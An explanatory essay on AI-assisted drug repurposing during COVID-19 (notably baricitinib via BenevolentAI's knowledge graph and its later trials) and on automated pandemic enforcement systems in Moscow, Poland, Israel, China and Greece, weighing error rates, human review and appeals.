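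In January 2020 the graph contained little about the new disease. Software extracted about 40,000 new relationships from recent papers, and the scientists checked the result by looking at which human proteins, pathways and biological processes had the most links to the virus. ACE2, the protein to which the virus attaches, came first, which was reassuring. CDSN, a skin protein, came second. It is also known as "S protein", the usual short name for the virus's spike, so the software had probably confused the two. A program that only counts links cannot detect such an error, which a biologist can spot immediately.

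The scientists then built a network of 556 proteins and revised it three times. After the first revision, they noticed a small cluster of proteins involved in clathrin-mediated endocytosis, in which a cell folds its membrane inwards to take in outside material. They suspected that the virus used this route, so they added more proteins associated with it, and then added proteins involved in inflammation. The scientists decided what to add each time, and each decision changed what the software could find next.

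Their final query was for approved drugs that act on both proteins in the endocytosis cluster and proteins that transmit inflammatory signals. It returned 16 drugs.

To choose among these, the scientists mainly considered whether a normal dose would put enough of the drug into the blood. The figures in Smith and colleagues allow a rough version of this calculation for AAK1, one of the endocytosis proteins. In a test without cells, baricitinib occupies half of the AAK1 at a concentration of about 13 nanomoles per litre (nM). It is two to five times less potent inside cells, so there it needs

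13 nM × (2 to 5) ≈ 26 to 66 nM.

After a normal dose, the free drug in the blood peaks at about 68 nM, which is just enough. The same calculation for three of the other drugs gives less encouraging results:

| Drug | Needed without cells | Loss of potency in cells | Needed in cells | Peak in the blood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib | 13 nM | 2–5 times | 26–66 nM | 68 nM |
| Sunitinib | 11 nM | 1–5 times | 11–55 nM | 8 nM |
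| Fedratinib | 35 nM | 30–100 times | 1,000–3,500 nM | 170 nM |
| Ruxolitinib | 3,500 nM | 7 times | 25,000 nM | 45 nM |

Sunitinib comes close to the concentration needed, but the scientists also judged its concentration far too low to calm inflammation. Baricitinib only narrowly passed. Nobody had measured how well these drugs block AAK1 in cells, so the scientists estimated each drug's loss of potency in cells from its effect on its usual targets, a method that Smith and colleagues call not very accurate. If the loss had been sixfold, baricitinib would have fallen short too.

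Baricitinib had practical advantages too. The kidneys clear it from the body, so doctors could probably combine it with antiviral drugs that the liver breaks down. *Knowledge Graphs for COVID-19*, a review of such systems, adds that patients take it once a day and that its side effects were acceptable. The company says the identification took 48 hours.

### From a letter to three trials

The team published its proposal on 4 February 2020 as a letter to *The Lancet* (Richardson, Griffin and colleagues, 2020, *Baricitinib as potential treatment for 2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease*). The letter suggested a trial, and a group of rheumatologists in Lombardy objected, according to ContagionLive's *Arguing the case for clinical testing of baricitinib for COVID19*. They knew the drug from treating arthritis and worried that it might disrupt interferon, a signal the body uses to fight viruses.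 If so, a drug that calmed the immune reaction could also make the infection worse. Smith and colleagues later gave reasons to expect this effect to be small, but settling the question required data from patients.

The first such data came from doctors who gave the drug without randomisation. In a group of patients in Verona who received baricitinib, deaths were 95 per cent lower than among patients who did not. Comparisons of matched patients in Spain and Italy gave reductions of 40 to 60 per cent. These figures can mislead, because doctors may give a new drug to patients who were more likely to survive anyway.

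Three large randomised trials followed. In *Baricitinib plus Remdesivir for Hospitalized Adults with Covid-19*, Kalil, Patterson and colleagues report ACTT-2, which compared baricitinib plus remdesivir with remdesivir alone. COV-BARRIER, the subject of *Efficacy and safety of baricitinib*, added baricitinib or a placebo to usual care, which for most patients included the steroid dexamethasone. The largest, described in *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, compared usual care with and without baricitinib in the United Kingdom.

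| Trial | Patients | Main outcome | Deaths within 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | Median recovery after 7 days with baricitinib and 8 without | 5.1% with, 7.8% without |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | 27.8% got worse with baricitinib and 30.5% without | 8.1% with, 13.1% without |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | Deaths within 28 days | 12.4% with, 13.6% without |

In ACTT-2, the benefit was greatest for patients on high-flow oxygen or non-invasive ventilation, whose median recovery time was 10 days instead of 18. The difference in deaths could have been due to chance (hazard ratio 0.65, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.39 to 1.09). Smith and colleagues nevertheless list it as a 35 per cent reduction in mortality.

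In COV-BARRIER, by contrast, the difference in the main outcome could have been due to chance, but deaths were 38 per cent lower with baricitinib. Statisticians treat such a result with caution, because a trial that measures many outcomes is likely to show a difference in one of them by chance.

RECOVERY was large enough to estimate the effect on deaths more precisely. After adjustment for age, the death rate was 13 per cent lower with baricitinib (rate ratio 0.87, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.77 to 0.99), or roughly one fewer death for every 60 to 80 patients treated. The combined estimate from eight earlier trials of baricitinib and related drugs was a 43 per cent reduction. Adding RECOVERY lowered that estimate to 20 per cent.

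Baricitinib saves lives, but the first favourable comparison exaggerated its benefit several times over. Trials were needed both to show that the drug works and to measure how much it helps, and a doctor choosing between it and another treatment needs to know both.

### Software, experts or trials?

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*, a review of AI in pharmacy, credits BenevolentAI's system with finding baricitinib as a treatment. The company's own scientists claim less for the software, describing "considerable guidance of machine enriched data by human intuition and knowledge".

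PubMed, the main catalogue of biomedical research, lists about 30 million papers. Without the software, no team could have searched them in two days for drugs that affect both endocytosis and inflammation. But people decided to look for that combination, and they discarded 15 of the 16 results. They also wrote down their questions and criteria, so responsibility for the proposal can be traced to people who understood it.

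It is less clear whether baricitinib worked for the reason the search suggested. Doctors already knew that the drug, a JAK inhibitor, suppresses inflammation by blocking enzymes that pass on inflammatory signals. The new idea was that it would also hinder infection, and experiments with human liver cells later supported this. But the trials counted recoveries and deaths, so their results can't show which of the two effects helped patients.

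Richardson and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt that the antiviral effect mattered much. Virus levels are often already falling by the time severely ill patients reach hospital, and in their 2022 review they note that only anti-inflammatory drugs had been shown to reduce deaths among hospital patients in randomised trials. So baricitinib may have worked mainly through the anti-inflammatory effect that rheumatologists already knew about. Five of the eight earlier trials in the combined analysis tested other JAK inhibitors, so doctors might have tried baricitinib without the knowledge graph, though perhaps later.

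The software and its users deserve joint credit for proposing baricitinib early and with good reasons. We know that it saves lives because patients agreed to take part in trials.

### Proposals that did not work out

In April 2020 Naudé mentioned another machine-learning proposal alongside baricitinib. Beck and colleagues had used a deep-learning model to estimate how strongly existing antiviral drugs would bind to the virus's proteins. The model predicted that atazanavir, an HIV drug, would bind most strongly to the protease, an enzyme the virus needs to multiply. Researchers in Brazil then found that atazanavir inhibited the virus in cell cultures.

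Atazanavir was then tested in patients in REVOLUTIOn, a randomised trial in Brazilian hospitals in 2021. The trial gave the drug to 64 patients and a placebo to 58, and the amount of virus did not fall noticeably faster with the drug. A highly ranked candidate had therefore passed a laboratory test but failed in a trial. The failure is not conclusive, because the trial was small and its patients were already in hospital, where antivirals tend to come too late.

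The evidence against the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine is stronger. Smith and colleagues mention another team that used a knowledge graph to identify 41 approved drugs as possible COVID-19 treatments. The list included anti-inflammatory steroids, which helped some patients, and hydroxychloroquine, which generally did not help. But doctors were interested in both for other reasons, so trials of these drugs did not really test the algorithm.

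### Why successes give no hit rate

A hospital can test lung software on a thousand scans and count the errors. A comparable figure for drug search would be

hit rate = proposed drugs that work / all proposed drugs.

Neither number is known for COVID-19. If the steroids count as one drug, one of the two candidates tested in randomised trials worked. As far as Smith and colleagues knew in 2021, nobody had tested the rest of the 41 drugs this way, so the hit rate for the whole list could be anything from about 2 per cent (1 of 41) to about 98 per cent (40 of 41). The tested drugs are also a poor sample, because researchers chose them for reasons such as existing medical interest.

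With enough lists, some will contain a successful drug by luck. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 teams each pick 40 drugs at random from 2,000 approved ones. Any one team has a 2 per cent chance of including a particular drug that works, but the chance that at least one team includes it is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

That team could then publish a convincing account of why its method succeeded. BenevolentAI did not pick at random, and it gave a plausible biological explanation for its proposal. But one success does not show how often its method would succeed.

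Outsiders can't easily work out the figure either. Luccioni and colleagues found that companies often relied on knowledge graphs that the public cannot access and described their models only vaguely. Even with a complete record of one company's proposals, outsiders would need to compare them with proposals from experienced pharmacologists working without the software, who might have done as well.

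To estimate a hit rate, researchers would have to publish their lists in advance and test a random sample from each, including some low-ranked drugs and some chosen by experts alone. Laboratories could do part of this cheaply. Testing such a sample in patients would be hard to justify, because it would mean giving sick people drugs that nobody expects to work. This is one reason oversight of drug search can't rely on a known error rate.

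### AI systems that plan the research

BenevolentAI's scientists chose each question themselves. Newer systems built on language models have taken over some of these choices.

In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), Swanson, Wu and colleagues describe a group of AI agents, which are language models set up to carry out tasks in several steps. The group's aim was to design nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, that bind to recent variants of the coronavirus. One agent acted as lead scientist and others acted as, for example, immunologist, machine-learning specialist and critic. They exchanged text in simulated meetings.

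The human researcher set this aim, wrote the meeting agendas and gave feedback, but contributed only about 1 per cent of the text. The agents chose to modify four known nanobodies instead of designing new ones, selected the software and produced 92 designs. People then made and tested the proteins. Two designs bound better to a recent variant than the nanobodies they came from, and still bound strongly to the original virus's spike.

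About 2 per cent of the designs met this demanding standard. The team could calculate this figure because it tested every design, which drug-repurposing projects can rarely do. But a protein that binds to the virus may still fail to prevent infection, and neither design has become a treatment.

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, went further in 2025. People chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which damages eyesight. Robin then proposed a biological mechanism, candidate drugs and experiments. Scientists ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and suggested what to test next. It identified ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. The evidence comes from experiments on cells, so nobody yet knows whether the drug would help patients with macular degeneration.

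Google's AI co-scientist, also from 2025, works from a research goal that a scientist writes in ordinary language. In one case, the goal was to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists helped choose which of the system's suggestions to test, and some of these drugs inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory.

People still chose the problem and did the laboratory work in all these projects. They gave up more control over the steps in between, particularly with Robin, which both proposed the drug and analysed the results. An error about how a measurement works may lead such a system to choose the wrong experiment and then misinterpret the outcome. A scientist who did not help to plan the experiment should therefore analyse at least the decisive data independently. Reading the system's explanation is a weaker check, because the explanation may repeat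 the error.

### Can trials do the judging?

No person seems to need to judge each candidate when AI is searching long lists on a computer or when the next step is a cheap test on cells. Little would be gained by having a pharmacologist approve each of a million simulated molecules. Drugs fail in trials for reasons that experts often cannot foresee, and expert objections can also be misleading, as the rheumatologists' reasonable worry about baricitinib shows. If a trial will expose a bad candidate anyway, an expert who rejects unusual proposals may do more harm than good by discarding a drug that works.

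It becomes weaker once patients are involved. Testing all 41 drugs from the knowledge graph separately, each with as many patients as RECOVERY's comparison of baricitinib, would take about 334,000 patients (41 × 8,156). RECOVERY needed fewer per drug because it was a platform trial. Such trials test several treatments within one organisation and can test more than one on the same patient. Even so, RECOVERY's organisers could study only a few drugs, so somebody had to choose them.

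That choice also affects how far doctors can trust a positive result. Suppose that trials detect 80 per cent of the drugs that work and wrongly favour 2.5 per cent of those that do not. The following invented figures compare two ways of choosing 100 drugs for testing:

| Drugs that really work | Correct positive results | False positive results | Share of positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
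| 5 of 100 | 4 | 2.4 | 63% |
| 20 of 100 | 16 | 2 | 89% |

With the poorer selection, more than a third of the drugs that pass do not work. A second trial would identify most of these, but it would need more patients and more time. A pass is much less reliable when the drugs tested come from a long list of guesses rather than a sensible shortlist.

Trials can also reject a drug that works for other patients. Richardson and colleagues recount that low-dose dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator, while deaths increased among those with mild disease. If researchers had tested it only on mild cases, they would have discarded one of the most useful treatments of the pandemic. When an AI system only links a drug to a disease, people must still decide who should receive it, how much, and on which day of the illness.

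A trial also depends on human oversight. In RECOVERY, the attending doctor could keep a patient out of the baricitinib comparison if the drug seemed unsuitable. An independent committee reviewed the results every two to four weeks and judged whether the evidence was strong enough to change treatment. The trial's leaders did not see the results by treatment until recruitment had closed, so their hopes for the drug could not influence when they stopped recruiting. These people needed the authority to protect the participants, but they did not need to know how BenevolentAI had found baricitinib.

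The argument fails altogether when patients receive a drug before the results are in. This is a particular danger with drug repurposing, because a pharmacy may well already stock an arthritis or malaria drug, unlike a newly designed nanobody. Doctors can often prescribe an approved drug off-label, meaning for a use the regulator has not approved, and many did so with hydroxychloroquine. Some early baricitinib patients also received hydroxychloroquine, which made it harder to tell what either drug did.

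Emergency authorisation, which lets a regulator permit a treatment on less evidence than usual, can have a similar effect. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients in March 2020 and withdrew the authorisation in June. The agency had much better evidence for its decision on baricitinib in November, when it used data from the ACTT-2 trial, according to MDedge. Important questions still remained open, because ACTT-2 had avoided steroids and was too small to detect a difference in deaths, according to an information sheet from the RECOVERY trial (2021).

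By then dexamethasone was a common treatment, so a doctor in December 2020 had to decide whether to give baricitinib with the steroid, instead of it, or not at all. No large trial had tested the combination. Later trials supported giving both, but the doctor could not have known that in advance, even with the software's help.

Waiting is also risky, because patients die while a trial recruits. If an untested drug looks promising enough to give to many patients, a hospital can offer it within a randomised trial where one is available. Some patients then get the drug at once, and doctors learn whether later patients should get it too. Where there is no trial, the doctor has to judge the individual drug, including its likely harm and how little evidence supports it. She should also tell the patient that the drug is unproven, and that a high rank on an AI-generated list is a reason to test a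 drug but isn't evidence that it works.

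## When may a machine's finding restrict a person's freedom?

A clinical trial gives people months to discover that a drug does not work. A quarantine order can take effect as soon as a text message arrives, before the person who receives it has had any chance to object. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on what the machine did and what people did. Four steps lead from the data to the effect on a person:

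- detecting a possible breach of a rule or a possible exposure to the virus
- identifying the person concerned
- deciding what should happen to them
- carrying out the decision, for example by sending an order or issuing a fine

During COVID-19, governments automated different parts of their pandemic response. Moscow and Poland used apps to check that people stayed at home. Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, searched phone data to find people who had been near a patient. Chinese cities gave residents coloured health codes, and Greece used a machine-learning system called Eva to choose which travellers to test.

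| System | Detecting | Identifying | Deciding and carrying out | Correcting an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow's app | Automatic | Automatic, from the patient's registration | Automatic fine | Complaint or lawsuit after the fine, often slow |
| Poland's app | Automatic | Probably automatic face comparison | Automatic report, then a visit by police or other services | New photo at once, or an explanation at the door |
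| Israel's phone tracking | Largely automatic | From phone records | Text message ordering quarantine | Appeal, with a legal deadline of 24 hours |
| China's health codes | Mostly automatic | From the person's phone account | Colour set by software or officials, enforced by guards | Complaint to local authorities, at varying speed |
| Eva | Estimated infection rates for groups | Not needed to estimate the rates | Software chose whom to test, and officials dealt with positive results | Laboratory result, usually within two days |

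### Moscow's automatic fines

On 21 April 2020 Moscow's mayor ordered anyone with symptoms of a respiratory disease, and everyone living with them, to stay at home for two weeks. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2020) describes how the city enforced the order. Doctors had patients sign a form whose small print required them to install an app called Social Monitoring. The app tracked the phone's location and, at random times, requested a selfie to prove its owner was at home with it. Anyone who missed a request was automatically fined 4,000 roubles (about 56 dollars).

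Such a fine is a solely automated decision, meaning one that has legal or similarly serious effects and is made without real human involvement. Such decisions do not require machine learning. A simple rule can establish that no photo arrived in time, and Moscow's system may usually have been right about that. But a missing photo does not show that someone went out. Some requests came at night, when people were asleep. One patient fell asleep in the ambulance taking her to hospital and was fined for not answering. Others tried to take the picture, but it froze or would not send.

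Irina Karabulatova, a professor who had not left her bed for over a year, was fined because she could not install the app. The doctor who visited her had said she probably didn't need it, but still had her sign the form. Although he knew she was bedridden, which made the check pointless, he could not exempt her. Meduza's *Self-quarantined Moscow professor says she was fined* (2020) reports that a city official promised on the radio to look into her case, but few people can count on that kind of review.

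Another woman told Euronews (*Coronavirus*, 2020) that the city had used evidence from an app she had never installed to fine her for leaving her apartment.

By 20 May, 60,000 people had installed the app and the city had issued 53,000 fines. *As Russia Lifts Lockdowns, Expanded Surveillance Network May Remain* gives the official total as 216 million roubles, which is 54,000 fines of 4,000 roubles. Almost one fine per installation could mean that many patients broke quarantine or that the system made many mistakes, but it is impossible to tell which from the totals alone. Human Rights Watch said that hundreds, if not thousands, of the fines were wrongful, while the head of the city's information technology department insisted that none were.

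Anyone who disagreed with a fine had to contest it afterwards. By the end of May the authorities had received over 2,500 complaints, and people had filed more than 200 lawsuits, according to Inquirer Technology's *Virus-tracking app angers thousands in Moscow with fines*. The city cancelled 468 fines because the app had requested the selfies in the middle of the night, but the mayor's deputy chief of staff ruled out an amnesty and pointed to the system for contesting fines, as the Concord Monitor reported. It is hard for people to prove that they were asleep at home, and a lawyer quoted in Republic World's *Patients critical of Russia virus tracking app* said that people had to prove their innocence while the authorities relied on the app's data alone.

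The 468 cancelled fines are less than 1 per cent of the total. They confirm one fault, but they don't show how many fines the other faults caused, because a fine that nobody successfully contested may still have been wrong. Human Rights Watch also warned that the app could discourage people from seeking tests or medical care. If it did, the fines may have helped the virus to spread.

### Poland's police visits

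Poland's Home Quarantine app also asked for selfies, but a missed one led to a visit. Users received a text message and had 20 minutes to take a photo while the app checked the phone's location. According to the Polish government, the app sent a reminder after ten minutes and asked for another photo if the first was unsuitable. If the user still failed, the system automatically reported this, and the police or another service checked whether the person was at home.

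The app's terms of use, the Polish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Regulamin aplikacji „Kwarantanna domowa”*, allowed these services to then impose a penalty. So the app detected a possible breach, but a person could look for better evidence before deciding on a fine. Someone who had slept through the message only had to come to the door, whereas in Moscow they would already have owed 4,000 roubles.

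There is some evidence of machine learning in only one of the two selfie apps, Poland's. Mileszyk and Tarkowski (2020), in *ADM Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, cite independent experts who thought the app most probably used automatic face recognition to compare each selfie with a reference photo. The government published no documentation of this, so outsiders could not check how often the comparison rejected the right person.

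Police had made more than 82.5 million visits to people in quarantine by late 2021, which took a great deal of their time. At the launch in March 2020, a ministry spokesman said people in quarantine could choose between the app and unexpected visits, as The Star's *Covid-19* (2020) reported. The app became mandatory on 1 April, but the visits continued. AlgorithmWatch's *Inside Poland's stay-at-home “selfie” app* describes a man who answered three requests a day from the app, but two officers still came daily and asked him to wave from his balcony. The article's author, who had to quarantine a year later, received neither requests nor visits. Other users changed their phones' location settings to fool the app.

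Poland's arrangement was therefore inefficient and missed some breaches, but its false alarms did less harm. One user did complain that officers kept bothering him about requests that had never reached his phone. But a few minutes with a police officer are easier to put right than the 11 fines, worth 620 dollars, that one Moscow patient discovered at the end of her quarantine (Jamaica Gleaner, *Virus-tracking app angers thousands in Moscow with fines*, 2020).

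### Israel's quarantine messages

Israel used phone data in two separate programmes. In one, the police made about 500 random location checks a day on people in quarantine, which helped them arrest 203 people. A parliamentary committee stopped this programme because of the harm to privacy, according to Engadget's *Israel halts phone tracking for COVID-19 quarantine*. The other programme was much larger and was used to find people who might need to enter quarantine.

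The Supreme Court of Israel's *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020) describes how the larger programme worked. After a positive laboratory test, the Health Ministry gave the Shin Bet the patient's name, identity number and phone number. The Shin Bet traced the patient's movements over the previous 14 days and looked for people who had been nearby for more than 15 minutes. It returned their names and phone numbers, with the date and place of exposure. Each of these people then got a text message telling them to isolate at home.

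The state told the court that locating and processing the contacts was largely automatic. Lubell (2021) describes the method as matching patients' locations against those of other phones nearby. Neither account mentions machine learning. A doctor or laboratory had confirmed the patient's infection, but the court's account doesn't mention anyone checking each contact before the message went out.

The system was meant to detect contact within two metres lasting at least 15 minutes. A phone's estimated position is often too imprecise for that, and it does not show whether a wall or ceiling separated two people. *Tracking Citizens* (Verfassungsblog, 2021) reports that the system flagged people in different apartments or on different floors in the same building as close contacts. *Israelis sue government for forcing them into quarantine* (Israel Hayom, 2020) reports that one person who sued the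 Israeli government over a quarantine message lived in London.

The published error figures differ widely, mainly because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 17% | People released after an appeal, as a share of everyone who got a message in the first week after tracking resumed in July 2020 |
| 54% | People released, as a share of those who appealed in the same week |
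| 62% | Accepted objections, as a share of all objections to quarantine orders in July and August 2020 |
| About 40% | Messages found on examination to be unjustified, as the Supreme Court noted in 2021 |
| 3.5% | Contacts located by the Shin Bet who later tested positive |

The Jerusalem Post's *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet's tracking system* reports that of 70,949 people who got a quarantine message, about a third appealed, and the ministry released close to 12,000 from quarantine. If it released only people who had not been exposed, at least 17 per cent of the messages were wrong. The true share could be higher, because nobody re-examined the cases of people who did not appeal. It was probably below 54 per cent, the share of appeals that succeeded, since people with a good reason to object are more likely to appeal.

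The 62 per cent comes from the State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Studies to Break the Chain of Transmission*. That figure may include orders that had nothing to do with the Shin Bet. Only 13 per cent of the objections failed, and the ministry closed the rest for other reasons.

A person can sit next to a patient for an hour and stay healthy, so the 3.5 per cent of phone-tracked contacts who later tested positive does not show how many of the others were flagged by mistake. The figure is still useful for comparing methods. In the State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, about 24 per cent of the contacts whom patients named in interviews later tested positive. For each infected person it found, phone tracking therefore sent about seven times as many people into quarantine as interviews did.

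Later figures narrowed the gap. According to Deccan Herald's *Israel's coronavirus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms*, the Health Ministry said phone tracking had sent 950,000 people into quarantine, of whom 46,000 (about 5 per cent) were infected, while ordinary contact tracing had found 900,000, of whom 63,000 (7 per cent) were infected. A researcher at the Israel Democracy Institute disputed the ministry's numbers and believed the Shin Bet had found far fewer infected people.

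Tracking did help. By early August 2020 it had located 17,719 people who turned out to be infected, equal to 28.5 per cent of the patients whose details the ministry had passed on. Interviews often began late. The comptroller examined 76 in Jerusalem and found that about 64 per cent had begun four or more days after the positive test, although tracing works best within one or two days.

The law of July 2020 let people appeal by declaring that they had not been at the place in question, and gave the ministry 24 hours to decide, according to the law firm Pearl Cohen. They had to stay in isolation until the ministry decided. But the hotline was overwhelmed, so some people struggled to get their appeals heard at all.

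The Supreme Court twice limited the programme. In April 2020 it accepted the government's initial decision because of the emergency, but required legislation by parliament for any further use. In March 2021 six of the seven judges found the programme's continued general use unreasonable and disproportionate. ACRI (2021), from the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, one of the petitioners, explains that the government could from then on use tracking mainly when a patient refused to cooperate with an interview or could not remember their contacts.

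Ministers were in command of the Shin Bet's tool throughout, since they had to renew its authorisation at least every 21 days. But approval of a whole system can be as perfunctory as approval of a single case, and Verfassungsblog argues that ministers renewed the authorisation almost automatically. It also argues that having the tool available weakened the incentive to develop alternatives.

### China's health codes and the red codes in Zhengzhou

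Chinese cities began introducing health codes in February 2020. A resident's phone showed a green, yellow or red code based on information such as recent travel and contact with patients. Guards at stations, shops and housing estates asked to see the code. In Hangzhou, one of the first cities to use the system, yellow could mean a week at home and red two weeks.

*In Coronavirus Fight, China Gives Citizens a Color Code* (Mozur, Zhong and Krolik, *The New York Times*, 2020) reported that some people got a red code without learning why. Local governments ran different versions and published little about how they worked. Rules based on travel, contacts and test results don't require machine learning, but outsiders could not rule out that some versions used it. The guard who could stop someone at the door saw only the colour, so he had no way to correct a mistake.

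In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, used red health codes for a purpose unrelated to the virus. Several rural banks had frozen deposits, and many of the customers who planned to travel to the city to demand their money found that their codes had turned red. The city's disciplinary commission later counted 1,317 affected depositors, 871 of whom had not been in Zhengzhou and had only scanned a location code that someone had sent them. The commission found that officials had ordered the red codes without authority, and it punished five of them.

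This case shows that adding human judgement to an automated system does not always protect people. Officials turned the depositors' codes red, when software using only health data would probably have left them green. The commission traced the decision to particular people, but only after the harm was done and under public pressure. When officials can change someone's status by hand, the system should record who did it and on what medical grounds, and someone outside their department should be able to check.

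### Eva at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020, Greece could not test every arriving traveller. *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes how a system called Eva distributed the available tests. Eva used reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system improves its choices by learning from the results of earlier ones.

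Travellers filled in a form before arrival, giving details such as their country and region of origin, age and sex. Eva sorted them into groups, used recent test results to estimate the share of each group that was infected, and chose whom to test. Most tests went to groups with high estimates, but Eva also sent some to groups for which it had little data.

The extra tests were necessary because a small sample can be misleading. If 20 travellers from a region have all tested negative, as many as 14 per cent of travellers from that region could still be infected, since at that rate 20 negative tests in a row would happen about 5 per cent of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). A system that tested only the groups with the worst results so far would miss those infections.

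Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have found with the same number of tests. They estimate that it also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on countries' published figures, such as cases or deaths per head, would have. Greece used Eva at its border but did not run the other policies alongside it, so both comparisons rely on models of what those policies would have achieved. People who built Eva also evaluated it. For both reasons, the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

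Nobody reviewed the selection of each traveller. Officials decided how to use the estimates in border policy, including whether people from a given country had to show a negative test before travelling. They also decided what would happen to travellers who tested positive.

### Why a test needs less review than a fine

Choosing someone for a test implies nothing about what they did. Greece could have picked the same traveller at random, and few people would ask for a hearing before a random test. If the software chose badly, the main harms are a swab, some inconvenience and the loss of a test that someone else could have had. The laboratory result then corrects the software's estimate for that traveller.

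Fining someone implies that they broke the rule, and group statistics cannot establish that. Even if 30 per cent of a neighbourhood's residents broke quarantine, any given resident would probably have obeyed it. Moscow had data on individuals, but people could also miss a selfie because of sleep, illness or a broken camera. A laboratory test automatically checked Eva's findings, but Moscow had no equivalent step, so someone had to find out why each selfie was missed.

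Officials still need to oversee which groups are tested. If a system keeps choosing travellers from one country, officials should check whether the infection rate there justifies it and whether the system has enough recent results. The argument for letting a system choose whom to test also depends on the test being a minor burden. If travellers had to wait two days in a locked room for the result, choosing them for a test would already be a serious restriction.

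Thermal cameras show how quickly a small burden grows when an alarm leads directly to a sanction. The cameras that Naudé described could screen 200 people a minute, or 12,000 an hour. In an invented example, 12 of these people are infected and six of the 12 have a fever. The camera catches 80 per cent of the fevers and raises a false alarm for 2 per cent of everyone else:

infected people flagged ≈ 6 × 0.80 ≈ 5

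false alarms ≈ 12,000 × 0.02 = 240

So the camera flags about 245 people an hour, of whom five are infected, and misses the other seven infected people. If staff spend three minutes checking each flagged person with a proper thermometer and a few questions, the station needs at least 12 people doing only these checks.

A manager with two guards can check only 40 of the 245 people the camera flags. Quarantining all 245 for 14 days without checks would isolate the five who are infected, but it would also confine the 240 who aren't for a combined 3,360 days. Letting most of the flagged people go unchecked would make the camera nearly useless. If the station can't find enough staff to do the checks, it should raise the camera's threshold or switch it off.

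The guards who do these checks only have to decide whether someone should take a laboratory test for COVID-19, and a mistake in that decision is easy to correct.

### Judgement first, or a quick appeal afterwards?

The best argument for acting automatically is speed. An infected person who stays at work while an official studies the file can infect colleagues. In September 2020, the Shin Bet's improved figure was that 4.6 per cent of located contacts later tested positive. At that rate, a day's delay for 1,000 contacts leaves up to 46 infected people free to meet others for another day. The actual harm is smaller, because some of them are not yet infectious and some would stay at home anyway, but it is not trivial.

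Reviewing every case also takes many people. At five minutes each, the 70,949 Israeli messages would have required about 5,900 hours of review in a week, or nearly 150 full-time staff. Israel was already short of contact tracers, with one for every 9,000 inhabitants, while Germany had one for every 4,000. Tired reviewers might also approve nearly everything because of automation bias. An automatic rule at least treats people alike, whereas an official may favour a friend or, as in Zhengzhou, target people who complain.

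The main weakness of a quick appeal is that it helps only those who make one. Suppose that an authority wrongly orders *W* people into quarantine for 14 days, that a share *a* of them appeal successfully, and that each appeal takes *t* days. The days of freedom they lose are

*W* × [*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × 14].

If half of 100 people appeal and get an answer in one day, the total is 750 days. If the answer takes four days, the total rises to 900. But if 90 per cent appeal, the total falls to 500 days, even with a four-day wait. Making appeals easy can therefore matter more than deciding them quickly, though most authorities would find it simpler to promise a deadline.

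Some people who object to a decision don't appeal because they are too ill to spend hours on a hotline, do not speak the language or expect to lose. The authority also learns nothing from their silence. Moscow's officials could claim there were no mistaken fines partly because their system recorded only missed selfies, not the reasons for them.

The choice between the two depends mostly on whether the consequence is urgent. Quarantine protects others only if it begins soon after exposure, but a fine can wait. Moscow could have waited a week before issuing a fine without causing any infections, provided that someone contacted the patient in the meantime. Reviewing 53,000 fines at five minutes each would have taken about 4,400 hours, or the work of roughly 28 people over four weeks. That seems affordable for a city that issued 216 million roubles in penalties. Reaching people by phone would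 have taken longer, but even three times the staff would not have been impossible.

Many countries already fine drivers automatically when a speed camera catches them, but those fines rest on stronger evidence than a missed selfie. A photograph of a speeding car with a measured speed is direct evidence of the offence, while a missed selfie is only a reason to suspect one. Drivers can also usually dispute the fine before paying. Delay might weaken the deterrent effect, but Poland's example suggests that an officer at the door within the hour probably deters people at least as well as a fine they discover later.

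The authority could send a message ordering someone to quarantine at home immediately, but the order would lapse after 24 hours unless an official had spoken to them or checked the evidence. This would put the deadline on the authority and also help people too ill or confused to appeal. An official who sees only the Shin Bet's list can do little more than approve it, so officials would still need a way to judge the case, such as asking whether the person was at the place and whether a wall separated them from the patient.

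Under this arrangement, a health ministry without enough staff in a surge would let orders lapse for thousands of people who really had been exposed. It could reduce the problem by calling the doubtful cases first, such as neighbours in the same building, and confirming clearer ones more quickly. If that is impossible, automatic orders that people can appeal may be less harmful for a few weeks than letting orders lapse, but the ministry should measure how many are wrong by checking a random sample, including people who did not appeal.

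A fine for breaking a provisional order still needs a person to judge the individual case. Someone who leaves home because she believes the order is an obvious mistake may be wrong, but a machine that has only her phone's location data can't judge how much blame she deserves.

### Notice, reasons and access

The Moscow patient with 11 fines had struggled for days with an app that crashed when she tried to take a photo. She learned the total only when her quarantine ended. Prompt notice of the first fine might have let her ask for help before the others followed. An authority that fines people automatically should at least confirm that a person has received notice of the first fine before issuing a second fine.

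Giving people the reasons for a restriction matters just as much, because they may need those reasons to appeal. A woman interviewed for The Forward's *Israel employs controversial tracking tool to fight surging COVID* learned from the message when she had supposedly been near a patient, but not where. She remembered being on the beach with two friends and then cycling home, and she spent four hours trying to reach the ministry. Yet to appeal under the law, she was expected to declare that she had not been at the place in question. According to the Supreme Court's description of the procedure, the Shin Bet gave the ministry the place of exposure, so the ministry should have been able to tell her.

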